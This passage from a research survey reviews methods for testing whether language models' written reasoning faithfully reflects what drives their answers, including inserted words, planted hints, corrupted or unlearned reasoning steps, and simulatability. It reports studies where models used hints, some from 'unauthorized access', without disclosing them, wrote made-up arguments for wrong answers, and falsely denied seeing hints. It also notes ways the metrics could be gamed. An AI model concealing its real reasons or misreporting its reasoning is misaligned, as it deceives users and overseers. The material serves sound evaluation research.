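The original insertion test uses only the top row and gives 12/20, or 60%. A wordy model that mentions 90% of inserted words regardless of their effect would have counts of 18 and 2 in the top row and 72 and 8 in the bottom row. It would score 90% on the insertion test, but its phi would be zero because 18 × 8 equals 2 × 72.

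The phi-CCT drops the probabilities used in the CCT but gives similar results. Across the models and prompts in the study, it accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the insertion test accounted for 9%.

### Rationale length and model size

The same study tested 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Siegel and colleagues made 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets: e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, where the task is to identify which of two sentences violates common sense. They used a language model to select the most natural-sounding 5% of candidate insertions. They also asked the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, for explanations of different lengths.

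Shorter explanations tended to score higher on the CCT and phi-CCT, partly because few insertions change the answer. For one 72-billion-parameter model on ComVE, only 1.4% did. For example, if 20 of 1,000 insertions change the answer, a full rationale that mentions 12 of the 20 influential words and 196 of the 980 others, the same rates as in the table above, has a phi of 0.14 instead of 0.36. A terse rationale that mentions 6 of the 20 and 20 of the 980 has a higher phi, 0.25, even though it misses 70% of the words that changed the answer.

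Siegel and colleagues propose another metric, F-AUROC, to avoid this. It treats a mention as a prediction that the word was influential, and plots the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential words mentioned. Each length instruction gives the model one point on the plot. The score is the area under the outer boundary of those points, and runs from 0.5 for uninformative mentions to 1. If each rationale in the example were a model's only point, the full one would score 0.70 and the terse one 0.64, which reverses their order. The score does not depend on how rare influential insertions are, and a model that can write both kinds of rationale gets credit for both.

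The 2025 study also defines how easily a metric can be gamed as the best score a model can get when its mentions are statistically independent of what influenced it. Such a model can get a perfect score on the insertion test but can't get above zero on the CCT or phi-CCT. However, this rules out only the crudest tricks. The insertions are all adjectives and adverbs, so a model trained to score well could learn to mention those and ignore everything else. The tests also check only for the exact word, so an explanation that calls the word irrelevant would count as mentioning it, while one that uses a synonym would not.

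Larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family, and faithfulness rose with accuracy on every metric. This is encouraging, but Siegel and colleagues caution that a capable model may well solve commonsense questions as a person would. If it has also learned to write explanations that people find natural, those explanations will match its reasoning even if they aren't based on it. The match could fail in the cases that matter most for oversight, where the model's real reason is one people would disapprove of.

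These tests also don't support the idea that explaining first is more faithful. Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent ranking between models that explained before answering and models that explained afterwards. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies a version of the CCT to questions about images. Post-hoc explanations scored higher than chain-of-thought for every model, averaging 0.30 against 0.20 on one dataset and 0.26 against 0.13 on the other. This may be because a model that has already answered can choose the detail that best supports its answer, and a detail that has just changed the answer is a good candidate.

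### Planting a hint

Random adjectives rarely sway a capable model. A hint about the answer is much more likely to, and users would want to know about such an influence. Turpin and colleagues introduced this form of the test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased the prompts toward particular answers, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the answers followed a positional pattern, or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted toward the suggested ones, but their chain-of-thought never mentioned the bias.

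In 2025 Anthropic ran the test on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Both are reasoning models, which write out extended reasoning before they answer. The researchers put a hint into a multiple-choice question, checked that the model had used it, and then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A, or fake metadata containing the answer. In other hints, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there.

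Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and R1 39% of the time. For the more troubling hints, such as the unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Rationales that left out the hints were substantially longer on average, so the models were not omitting them for brevity. Training Claude on hard math and coding problems at first increased how often it mentioned the hints, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

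In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer. In one example, the question asks which of four things increases cancer risk, the hint points to fish, and the model argues at length that fish is correct.

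Young repeated the main experiment on R1 and 11 other open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. Hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 20% to 45% of cases, depending on the model, for a total of 10,276 switched answers. The overall disclosure rate was 70%, much higher than Anthropic had found, and ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation.

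The disclosure rate depends heavily on what counts as disclosure. Young measured it in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, any rationale containing certain keywords counted as disclosure, and three other language models judged the rest.

| What the hint tells the model | Judged by Claude | Keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|
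| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that they only presented their answer as depending on the professor's opinion about half the time. R1 disclosed 75% of its hints here, compared with 39% in Anthropic's experiment. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit this time, the judge used a broader standard, and R1 itself may have changed. With differences this large, comparing disclosure rates between studies makes little sense.

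A model may also acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. By a rougher keyword count, the 12 models acknowledged hints in about 87% of their reasoning traces but only 29% of their final answers, so a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its traces and in none of its final answers. Young calls this suppression, but final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

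Where a hint appears matters too. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares cues in the user's message with cues in text that a tool returns to the model. It combines two rates into one figure, the share of all answers that follow a cue without saying so:

$$\text{silent influence} = \text{rate of following the cue} \times (1 - \text{rate of disclosure}).$$

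A model that follows 40% of cues and discloses 75% of those it follows is silently influenced 10% of the time. A model that follows 10% of cues and discloses only 25% of those is silently influenced less often, 7.5% of the time, despite its lower disclosure rate. For all 15 models in the study, silent influence was higher for cues from tools, by 3 to 21 percentage points. This is a concern for question answering because many systems get their evidence from a search tool.

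### Whether leaving out a hint makes a rationale unfaithful

All of these tests count an omission against the rationale. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread across so many operations that any readable account of it has to be selective. A rationale can therefore leave out the hint while correctly reporting other things that affected the answer.

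Zaman and Srivastava repeated the hint test on three small models with questions from OpenBookQA, StrategyQA and a third dataset. In every setting, at least 80% of the rationales for answers that followed the hint did not mention it. They then applied other tests, which alter the written reasoning or the model rather than the question, and many of the same rationales passed.

They also tried generating more rationales. If a model leaves out the hint only because it has to be selective, some of its other attempts should include it. They generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ hint-following responses would mention the hint:

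$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

where $n$ is the number of responses that followed the hint and $c$ the number of those that mentioned it. For hints from a professor, this reached almost 0.9 at $k = 16$ for one model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For hints in metadata, or hints that marked the suggested option with a black square, extra attempts made little difference.

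This supports their view less than it may seem to. A model that mentions the hint in only 10% of its responses has about an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. The result shows that the model can report the hint, but a user normally gets one rationale, which at that rate would omit the hint nine times out of ten. For the metadata and black-square hints, even the claim that the model can report the hint mostly fails.

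Still, they are right that an omission doesn't make the stated reasons false. Suppose a hint points to option C, and the model reconsiders C and finds a sound argument it had missed. That argument may have decided the answer, in which case the rationale is accurate but omits what prompted the second look. The defense is much less convincing when the hint is wrong and the model writes a bad argument that it would not have accepted otherwise, as in the cancer example. All of Young's hints were wrong, so the cases where the rationale didn't mention the hint are more likely to be of this kind.

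Some rationales make false statements about the input, which can't be excused as omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings that reasoning models stated "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint to answer.

An unmentioned hint matters a great deal to someone trying to predict the model's answers, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to check the answer. By design, these tests include only cases where the hint changed the answer, so a reader who saw only the argument for C would wrongly expect the model to choose C without the hint.

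### When models stop following hints

A hint test can measure disclosure only when the hint changes the model's answer. As models improve, they make fewer of the mistakes that such tests rely on, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They instead measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, which doesn't require the model to make a mistake.

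Part of the problem is sample size. If a model follows 2% of 500 hints, researchers have only ten cases. If it discloses the hint in five of them, the disclosure rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. The insertion test has the same weakness, but researchers can compensate by making more insertions. At the 1.4% rate on ComVE, 20,000 insertions give about 280 changed answers.

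Testing more questions doesn't make models' disclosure rates comparable, however, because the models follow hints on different sets of questions. A strong model will mostly follow wrong hints on questions where it was already unsure, while a weak model will follow them on easy questions too. A difference in their disclosure rates may therefore have little to do with how honestly they report influences. Anthropic found lower disclosure on harder questions, so a model that has stopped following hints on easy ones could look less faithful without having changed how it reports hints.

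Planted hints still provide some signal. The models Young tested followed between a fifth and nearly half of them, and later Claude models also follow some wrong hints, though less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. It is good if a model stops deferring to a planted hint attributed to a professor, but that doesn't show that its rationales are faithful about the influences that remain, which a test based on planted hints can't detect.

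## Faithfulness tested by altering the written reasoning or the model

Researchers can also test faithfulness by keeping the question the same and altering the model's written reasoning or the model itself. If the model reached its answer through that reasoning, damaging the reasoning should affect the answer. These tests don't need the model to follow a planted hint, so researchers can run them on ordinary questions.

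### Four changes to a chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four tests of this kind. Suppose a model gets the question about whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, and writes:

1. The Harlem Renaissance took place in the 1920s and 1930s.
2. Al Capone lived from 1899 to 1947.
3. So he was an adult when its writers were publishing.
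4. So he could have read their works, and the answer is yes.

In early answering tests, researchers cut off the model's written reasoning after no sentences, one, two, and so on, and ask for a final answer each time. If the answer never changes, the reasoning made no difference to it and counts as unfaithful. If the answer changes only once the model has written a key fact, the reasoning passes the test.

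In the "adding mistakes" test, a second model corrupts one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continues from there. The second model might, for example, change the dates to "1899 to 1907". If the original model relies on the text, it should conclude that Capone died as a child and answer no. If it still says yes, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. In a real example, the second model changed a 24% in an algebra problem to 20%. The original model then calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

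Paraphrasing rewords the opening sentences without changing their meaning, so the answer should stay the same. For example, a reworded sentence might read "Capone was born in 1899 and died in 1947". If the answer changes, the reasoning counts as unfaithful, because the change suggests that the model had hidden information in its choice of words.

The filler test replaces all the reasoning with dots. Writing more text gives a model more computation before it answers, and the model might use that computation for reasoning it never writes down. If accuracy had risen with the dots, Lanham and colleagues would therefore have taken that as a sign of unfaithfulness. Later researchers, including Zaman and Srivastava, apply the test to single questions and instead call the reasoning unfaithful if replacing it with dots leaves the answer unchanged.

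Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Paraphrasing the written reasoning barely affected accuracy, and replacing it with dots did not raise accuracy, so they found no sign of hidden messages or hidden computation. The effects of cutting the reasoning short or corrupting it varied widely between datasets. The last two columns of the table show roughly the share of answers that changed in these two tests, averaged over the points where the text was cut or corrupted.

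| Dataset | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied least on its reasoning in tasks it could already do without it. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the model's answers but hardly improved them, so a model can rely on its reasoning even when that reasoning isn't good.

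Larger models also relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight datasets, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues concluded that models seem to reason faithfully on a given task only at a certain level of capability, and not above it.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, question this conclusion. They first measured unfaithfulness as the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and found a similar pattern in other models. Then they corrected for models that favor a particular letter, because a weak model that nearly always picks option A will give the same answer whatever it writes. They divided the original score by how often the model keeps the same letter when the options are shuffled.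 Suppose a weak model and a strong model each give the same answer 90% of the time with and without reasoning. If the weak model also keeps its letter 90% of the time after shuffling, its corrected score is 0.9/0.9 = 1. A strong model that follows the content will keep its letter only about 25% of the time with four options, so its corrected score is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6.

After this correction, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variance in unfaithfulness. Bentham and colleagues doubt that more accurate models are automatically less faithful, and they advise against using the measure. Part of the correlation comes from the correction, because an accurate model has to change its answer letter when the options are reordered. But their objection holds even without the correction, because the measure counts a model as less faithful if it can answer without writing out its reasoning.

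### What a surviving answer shows

A model's answer may stay the same after errors are added to its written reasoning, either because the model never used the reasoning or because it could reach the answer another way. For example, a capable model can give roughly correct dates for Capone's life without the written reasoning. If the false date 1907 is inserted and the answer doesn't change, the reasoning is scored as unfaithful, although most users would want the model to ignore the error.

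Redundancy is a problem here, as it is in erasure tests. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) estimates that the share of steps affecting the answer was 91% for DeepSeek-R1 on grade-school math problems, 37% for a MiniMax model and close to zero for Grok-4. The paper treats 37% as consistent with about three overlapping lines of reasoning. However, if the text contains just two complete arguments, no single step will seem to matter, even if the model relies on the text.

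A changed answer is also ambiguous because models rarely see half-finished reasoning or rows of dots in training, so the unfamiliar text may itself change the answer, as in erasure tests. Lanham and colleagues suggest this may be why dots slightly lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by having the model write the rest of its reasoning many times and selecting the versions with the desired property, so that all the text is the model's own. In decision-making tasks, artificial edits had small and unstable effects compared with this method. Deleting a sentence may also fail because the model writes it again, so Macar and colleagues count how many attempts it takes before the sentence's content stays out.

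The results also depend on where the reasoning states the answer. *CRoS* (2026) inserts one sentence revealing the answer, varies its position, and leaves the other steps unchanged. The early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on the position, and the adding-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that sensitivity to corrupted reasoning follows the location of the answer text. If the Capone rationale opened with "The answer is yes", the model could copy that answer after almost every cut, even though the rationale's argument would be the same.

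A fundamental difficulty for these tests is that a rationale can accurately describe a computation without causing the answer. Someone who adds two numbers in their head may then write out the steps accurately, but crossing out a line won't change their answer. A model could likewise compare Capone's dates internally before writing its first word. Early answering would count its reasoning as unfaithful, even though the description is true. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, but say there are more ways for it to be unfaithful.

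Reasoning can also cause the answer without accurately explaining it. Suppose a planted hint leads a model to write a slanted argument that determines its answer but never mentions the hint. Removing the argument would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass a test that removes it, even though it hides the hint's role from readers. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint can carry part of the hint's influence. They take this as evidence that such reasoning is more than a justification added afterward.

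### Comparing what drives the answer and the rationale

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, because they only compare a model's outputs with each other. A model might produce its answer and explanation by separate internal processes that happen to agree, or it might contradict itself while using the same process for both.

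Their own method, CC-SHAP, looks at how the model uses its input. It relies on Shapley values, which estimate how much each input word contributes to an output. To get them, the method hides many different combinations of words and averages how much the output's probability changes when a given word is added back. It does this for the answer and for each word of the rationale, then averages over the rationale. After scaling, each input word $j$ has a contribution $a_j$ to the answer and $e_j$ to the rationale, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two sets:

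$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}.$$

For example, suppose "Capone", "Harlem" and "read" contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the answer, but 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the rationale. The score is 0.27/(0.648 × 0.616), or about 0.68. It would be 1 if the contributions were identical and −1 if they were exactly opposite.

Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with earlier tests on 11 models and five tasks, using 100 examples per task, and found that the tests disagreed widely. On e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. On the same task, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, passed the planted-hint and paraphrasing tests every time and failed the early-answering, filler and adding-mistakes tests every time. Its answers mostly stayed the same after the edits, which some tests count as faithful and others as unfaithful.

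Lanham and colleagues designed each of their tests to rule out one kind of failure, so a model could easily pass one and fail another. This disagreement therefore doesn't prove that the tests all miss faithfulness. To find out which tests are right, researchers need rationales whose faithfulness they already know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) try to construct them in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*.

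Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that the objection also applies to CC-SHAP. It shows whether a model relies on the same words for its answer and its rationale, but not whether it uses them in the same way. For example, a model could answer yes because it associates "Capone" and "Harlem" with the same decade, then rely on the same two words to write a false story about Capone visiting Harlem. The method is also slow, taking around four minutes per example.

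### Removing a step from the model's weights

Deleting Capone's dates from the text doesn't delete them from the model, which may still have them stored in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the information from the weights. Their test, FUR, works as follows:

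1. The model writes its reasoning, and the researchers split it into sentences.
2. They take one sentence and briefly train the model to make its content words less likely, with a penalty for changing other outputs.
3. They ask the altered model the question again, without letting it write any reasoning.
4. They restore the original model and repeat this for the next sentence.

If the answer changes after any of these removals, the reasoning counts as faithful. For example, if the model stops saying yes once it has unlearned Capone's dates, its answer probably depended on them. Tutek and colleagues checked that unlearning had not broken the model by asking it 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, about 95% or more of those answers stayed the same, and scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

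The table gives the percentage of rationales that each test counted as faithful on two of the four datasets.

| Model | OpenBookQA: unlearning | OpenBookQA: adding mistakes | StrategyQA: unlearning | StrategyQA: adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 44% | 18% | 31% | 32% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 69% | 46% | 71% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 36% | 48% | 30% |
| Phi-3 mini | 46% | 38% | 22% | 50% |

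Unlearning gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. These percentages cover only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, since otherwise the answer without reasoning would be weak evidence about the rationale. Lanham and colleagues' simplest measure detects no reliance on the reasoning for exactly these questions, yet the answer changed in 22% to 71% of cases when the model unlearned something it had written. A model may therefore depend on the knowledge in a step even if it doesn't need to write the step down.

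Reasoning is contextually faithful if the model uses the text it has written, and parametrically faithful if the text matches the knowledge in the weights that produces the answer. If a model internally compares dates it has memorized and then reports them, its reasoning is parametrically faithful even if the model ignores the text. If a model copies a date from a search result into its reasoning, it may use the text without having the date in its weights, so unlearning is then the wrong test.

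The two kinds of test can also rank models differently. Zaman and Srivastava applied both to reasoning that had left out a planted hint. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the testable cases passed FUR with every dataset and kind of hint. Gemma 3 4B did worse on FUR but better on the filler test, so it seems to depend more on its written text and less on matching knowledge in its weights.

Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness, because the unlearning may fail or the model may have another route to the answer. The test can also overstate faithfulness. An explanation passes if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, and that sentence may be the one that states the conclusion. Making "the answer is yes" less likely could change the answer without showing that the model relied on the earlier steps. Tutek and colleagues also found that stronger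 unlearning changed more answers, with a correlation of 0.935, and took this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more damage to the model, and the checks on other questions only partly rule out that damage as the cause.

They also asked people how well individual steps supported the model's answer. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning the steps, so readers can't reliably tell which steps matter by how important they sound.

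More targeted interventions may help. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) finds internal features that are active both when the model predicts an answer and when it reasons. Switching these features off made the answer less likely, and keeping only these features largely restored it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) proposes changing the model's internal state so that a specific new answer should follow. This is a stricter test than checking whether the original answer changes, because general damage to the model is unlikely to produce the predicted answer.

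### Training rationales to score well

Once researchers can score rationales automatically, they can also try to improve the scores. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, use what they call a contrary-hint score. An earlier version of the paper, *FaithLM* (2024), illustrates it with the question of whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers no, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. A language model then writes the opposite statement, that similar poles pull each other closer, and the researchers put it in front of the question. The model now says yes, so the explanation counts as faithful. If $E$ is the explanation and $\neg E$ its opposite, the score is the drop in the probability of the original answer:

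$$S = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\hat{y} \mid x, \neg E).$$

If the probability of "no" fell from 0.9 to 0.2, the score would be 0.7. FaithLM gives the explanation and its score back to the model that wrote it, prompts it for a better explanation, and repeats this until the answer flips or the steps run out. It can improve the prompt used to request explanations in the same way.

In the 2024 experiments, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 explained the answers of two smaller models on three datasets: one for reading comprehension, one about causes and effects, and ECQA. On all three, the explanations after 20 steps scored well above ones that models had written in a single attempt. On ECQA, automatic judges also rated them as more similar to the human explanations. Chuang and colleagues report the same two kinds of improvement in the published version.

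The higher scores are weak evidence of greater faithfulness, because the procedure searches directly for explanations whose opposites change the answer. The statement that similar poles attract nearly states the new answer, and a model that follows instructions would adopt it however it had reached the old one. An explanation that simply restates the answer could score very well, since its opposite would point the model to a different answer. The explaining model also has no access to the other model's workings. The similarity to human explanations is evidence of plausibility, which is separate from faithfulness.

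Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, train models on a measure like CC-SHAP. They estimate how much each word of the question influences the answer and the explanation, then compare the two rankings. With $m$ words and a difference in rank of $d_j$ for word $j$, the score is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

If two rankings of four words differ only in the order of the top two, $\rho$ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Real scores were much lower. In one ECQA example, the words "sails" and "windy" had the most influence on the answer "windy". The best of five explanations, that wind fills sails, scored 0.25, and the worst, which focused on calm seas, scored 0.08.

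For each question, Admoni and colleagues took the best and worst of five explanations and trained the model with direct preference optimization, which makes the best more likely relative to the worst. For Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, the average score rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and the average for the worst of the five rose from 0.05 to 0.08. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.5%, and three annotators found the explanations about as plausible as before. Training on the best explanations alone lowered the average to 0.11. Models trained on one dataset also improved on others, usually by about 10% to 14% when the same model answered and explained.

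These gains are real but small, and they largely disappeared when Admoni and colleagues measured word influence in another way. Their two methods were LIME, which alters the input and measures how the output changes, and a gradient-based method, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the model's internal representation of the words. The two methods ranked the same explanation best about 20% of the time. Admoni and colleagues call this agreement moderate, but random picks from the five explanations would also match 20% of the time. A model trained to score well on one method is therefore learning a ranking that hardly matches the other's, and it is unclear which method, if either, tracks faithfulness.

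Training on the text interventions can make the reasoning worse. In *CRoS*, models rewarded for changing their answers when their reasoning was cut short wrote less informative reasoning, and models rewarded for being affected by inserted mistakes explored less and corrected themselves less often. Unlearning may be a better target. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training for parametric faithfulness, which is measured by unlearning, improved contextual scores more consistently than the reverse.

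## Simulatability: predicting the model's answer from its rationale, and the problem of leaked answers

The tests described so far alter the question, the written reasoning or the model. A simpler test changes none of these and measures how well an observer, called the simulator, can predict the model's answer from its rationale. Simulatability on the original question is the simulator's accuracy with the rationale minus its accuracy without it. If a simulator correctly predicts 60 of a model's 100 answers from the questions alone, and 83 when it also sees the rationales, simulatability is 23 percentage points.

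The subtraction is necessary because people and models can often guess an answer without a rationale. But it doesn't correct for rationales that simply state the answer, and most later metrics are attempts to fix this.

### The first tests with people

The idea comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which describes two tasks for comparing explanations without a particular application in mind. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output.

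Forward simulation is trivial if the explanation contains the output. For example, LIME's explanations include an estimate of the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed user tests that avoid this problem. They had 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of two kinds of classifier. One labeled movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

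In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new outputs again. The new inputs never came with explanations, so participants could improve only by learning about the model. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so guessing the right answer would not help.

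The 2,166 responses provided little evidence that any of the five explanation methods helped. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data (p = 0.014), and a method that explains a prediction by showing a similar known example raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). No other difference was statistically significant. Even the two significant results are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons and chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05. The confidence intervals were also wide, typically around 10 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

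In one of the failures, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and participants had to predict its rating after "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed. One explanation method gave "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for the positive rating, but participants needed to know how the model would rate the sentence without that word. The rating became negative, and only 7 of 13 responses across all the methods were correct.

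Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. These ratings did not predict whether they would guess the model's answer correctly, so they are a poor substitute for testing whether explanations help. On the movie reviews, an increase from 4 to 5 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

These were classification tasks, and the explanations were word weights, rules or examples. For question answering, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a similar result from Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018), who found that highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about the image.

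### Rationales that give the answer away

Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test items, but researchers who apply simulatability to free-text rationales usually give the simulator the rationale for the same question whose answer it has to predict. The rationale can then leak the answer again. A model trained by Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, answered the hamburger question with "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". Anyone could predict the answer from this explanation without seeing the question, but the explanation gives no reason for the answer.

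In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define label leakage as occurring when a simulator can predict the model's answer from the rationale alone. Their simulator is a T5-Base model trained to predict the model's answers. During training, they randomly hid either the question or the rationale so that the simulator could later predict from the question, the rationale or both.

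Let $c_i(\cdot)$ be 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the model's answer to question $i$ from the text in parentheses, and 0 otherwise. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) averages the gain separately for the $n_1$ leaking rationales and the $n_0$ others, then gives the two averages equal weight:

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,c_i(r)=k}\big[c_i(x,r)-c_i(x)\big], \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1}{2}.$$

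Suppose that 80 of 100 rationales leak the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 don't leak and lower it by 5 points. The raw score is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 = 23, and the gain comes entirely from the leaking rationales. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (30 − 5)/2 = 12.5.

The table shows how much this matters on CoS-E. For the human explanations, the simulator predicted the human answer.

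| Source of the explanation | Simulator's accuracy with it | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Model explains every option, then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| Model explains, then chooses | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Model answers, then explains its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Model answers and explains, without basing the explanation on its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 |

The model that answers and then explains has the highest simulator accuracy, above the human explanations, but its LAS is indistinguishable from zero. The LAS figures have margins of error of 2 to 4 points, so the difference in LAS between this model and the human explanations is far too large to be noise.

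A negative LAS means that explanations misled the simulator. This can happen with human explanations too. In one CoS-E question about when people buy more products, the correct answer is an economic boom. The human explanation is "being able to use", which repeats a wrong option word for word. The simulator predicted correctly without the explanation but incorrectly with it.

LAS has clear weaknesses. By the simulator's estimate, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the answer. At 97%, the 30 non-leaking rationales out of 1,000 count as much as the other 970, so a few odd cases can move the score a lot. The adjustment also reduces the reward for giving away the answer but doesn't eliminate it. In the worked case, the 80 leaking rationales still contribute 15 points, though all of them might only restate the answer.

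The leakage test doesn't distinguish a rationale that restates the answer from one that gives a good reason for it. The human rationale "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" probably counts as leaking, since the other options are "tasty" and "indigestion", but it supports the answer. Hase and colleagues accept that good explanations will often leak. They use the test to sort rationales into two groups for comparison, not to judge which are bad.

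Three of the researchers took the simulator's role for 600 items to check it against people. Their judgments of leakage correlated fairly well with the simulator's (0.53), but their scores for individual explanations correlated only weakly (0.29). Crowd workers' ratings of explanation quality did not follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, which is another reason to be careful with plausibility ratings.

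### Predicting the correct answer instead

Wiegreffe and colleagues use a variant in which the simulator predicts the correct answer instead of the model's answer. Other researchers call the resulting accuracy gain "rationale quality" (RQ). RQ is the same as human utility when the simulator is a person, and close to predictive utility when it is a model.

When the model's answer is wrong, a rationale can raise simulatability but lower RQ. This happens if a model answers "indigestion" to the hamburger question and explains that hamburgers upset people's stomachs. As Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge, a low RQ can therefore mean that either the rationales or the model's answers are poor.

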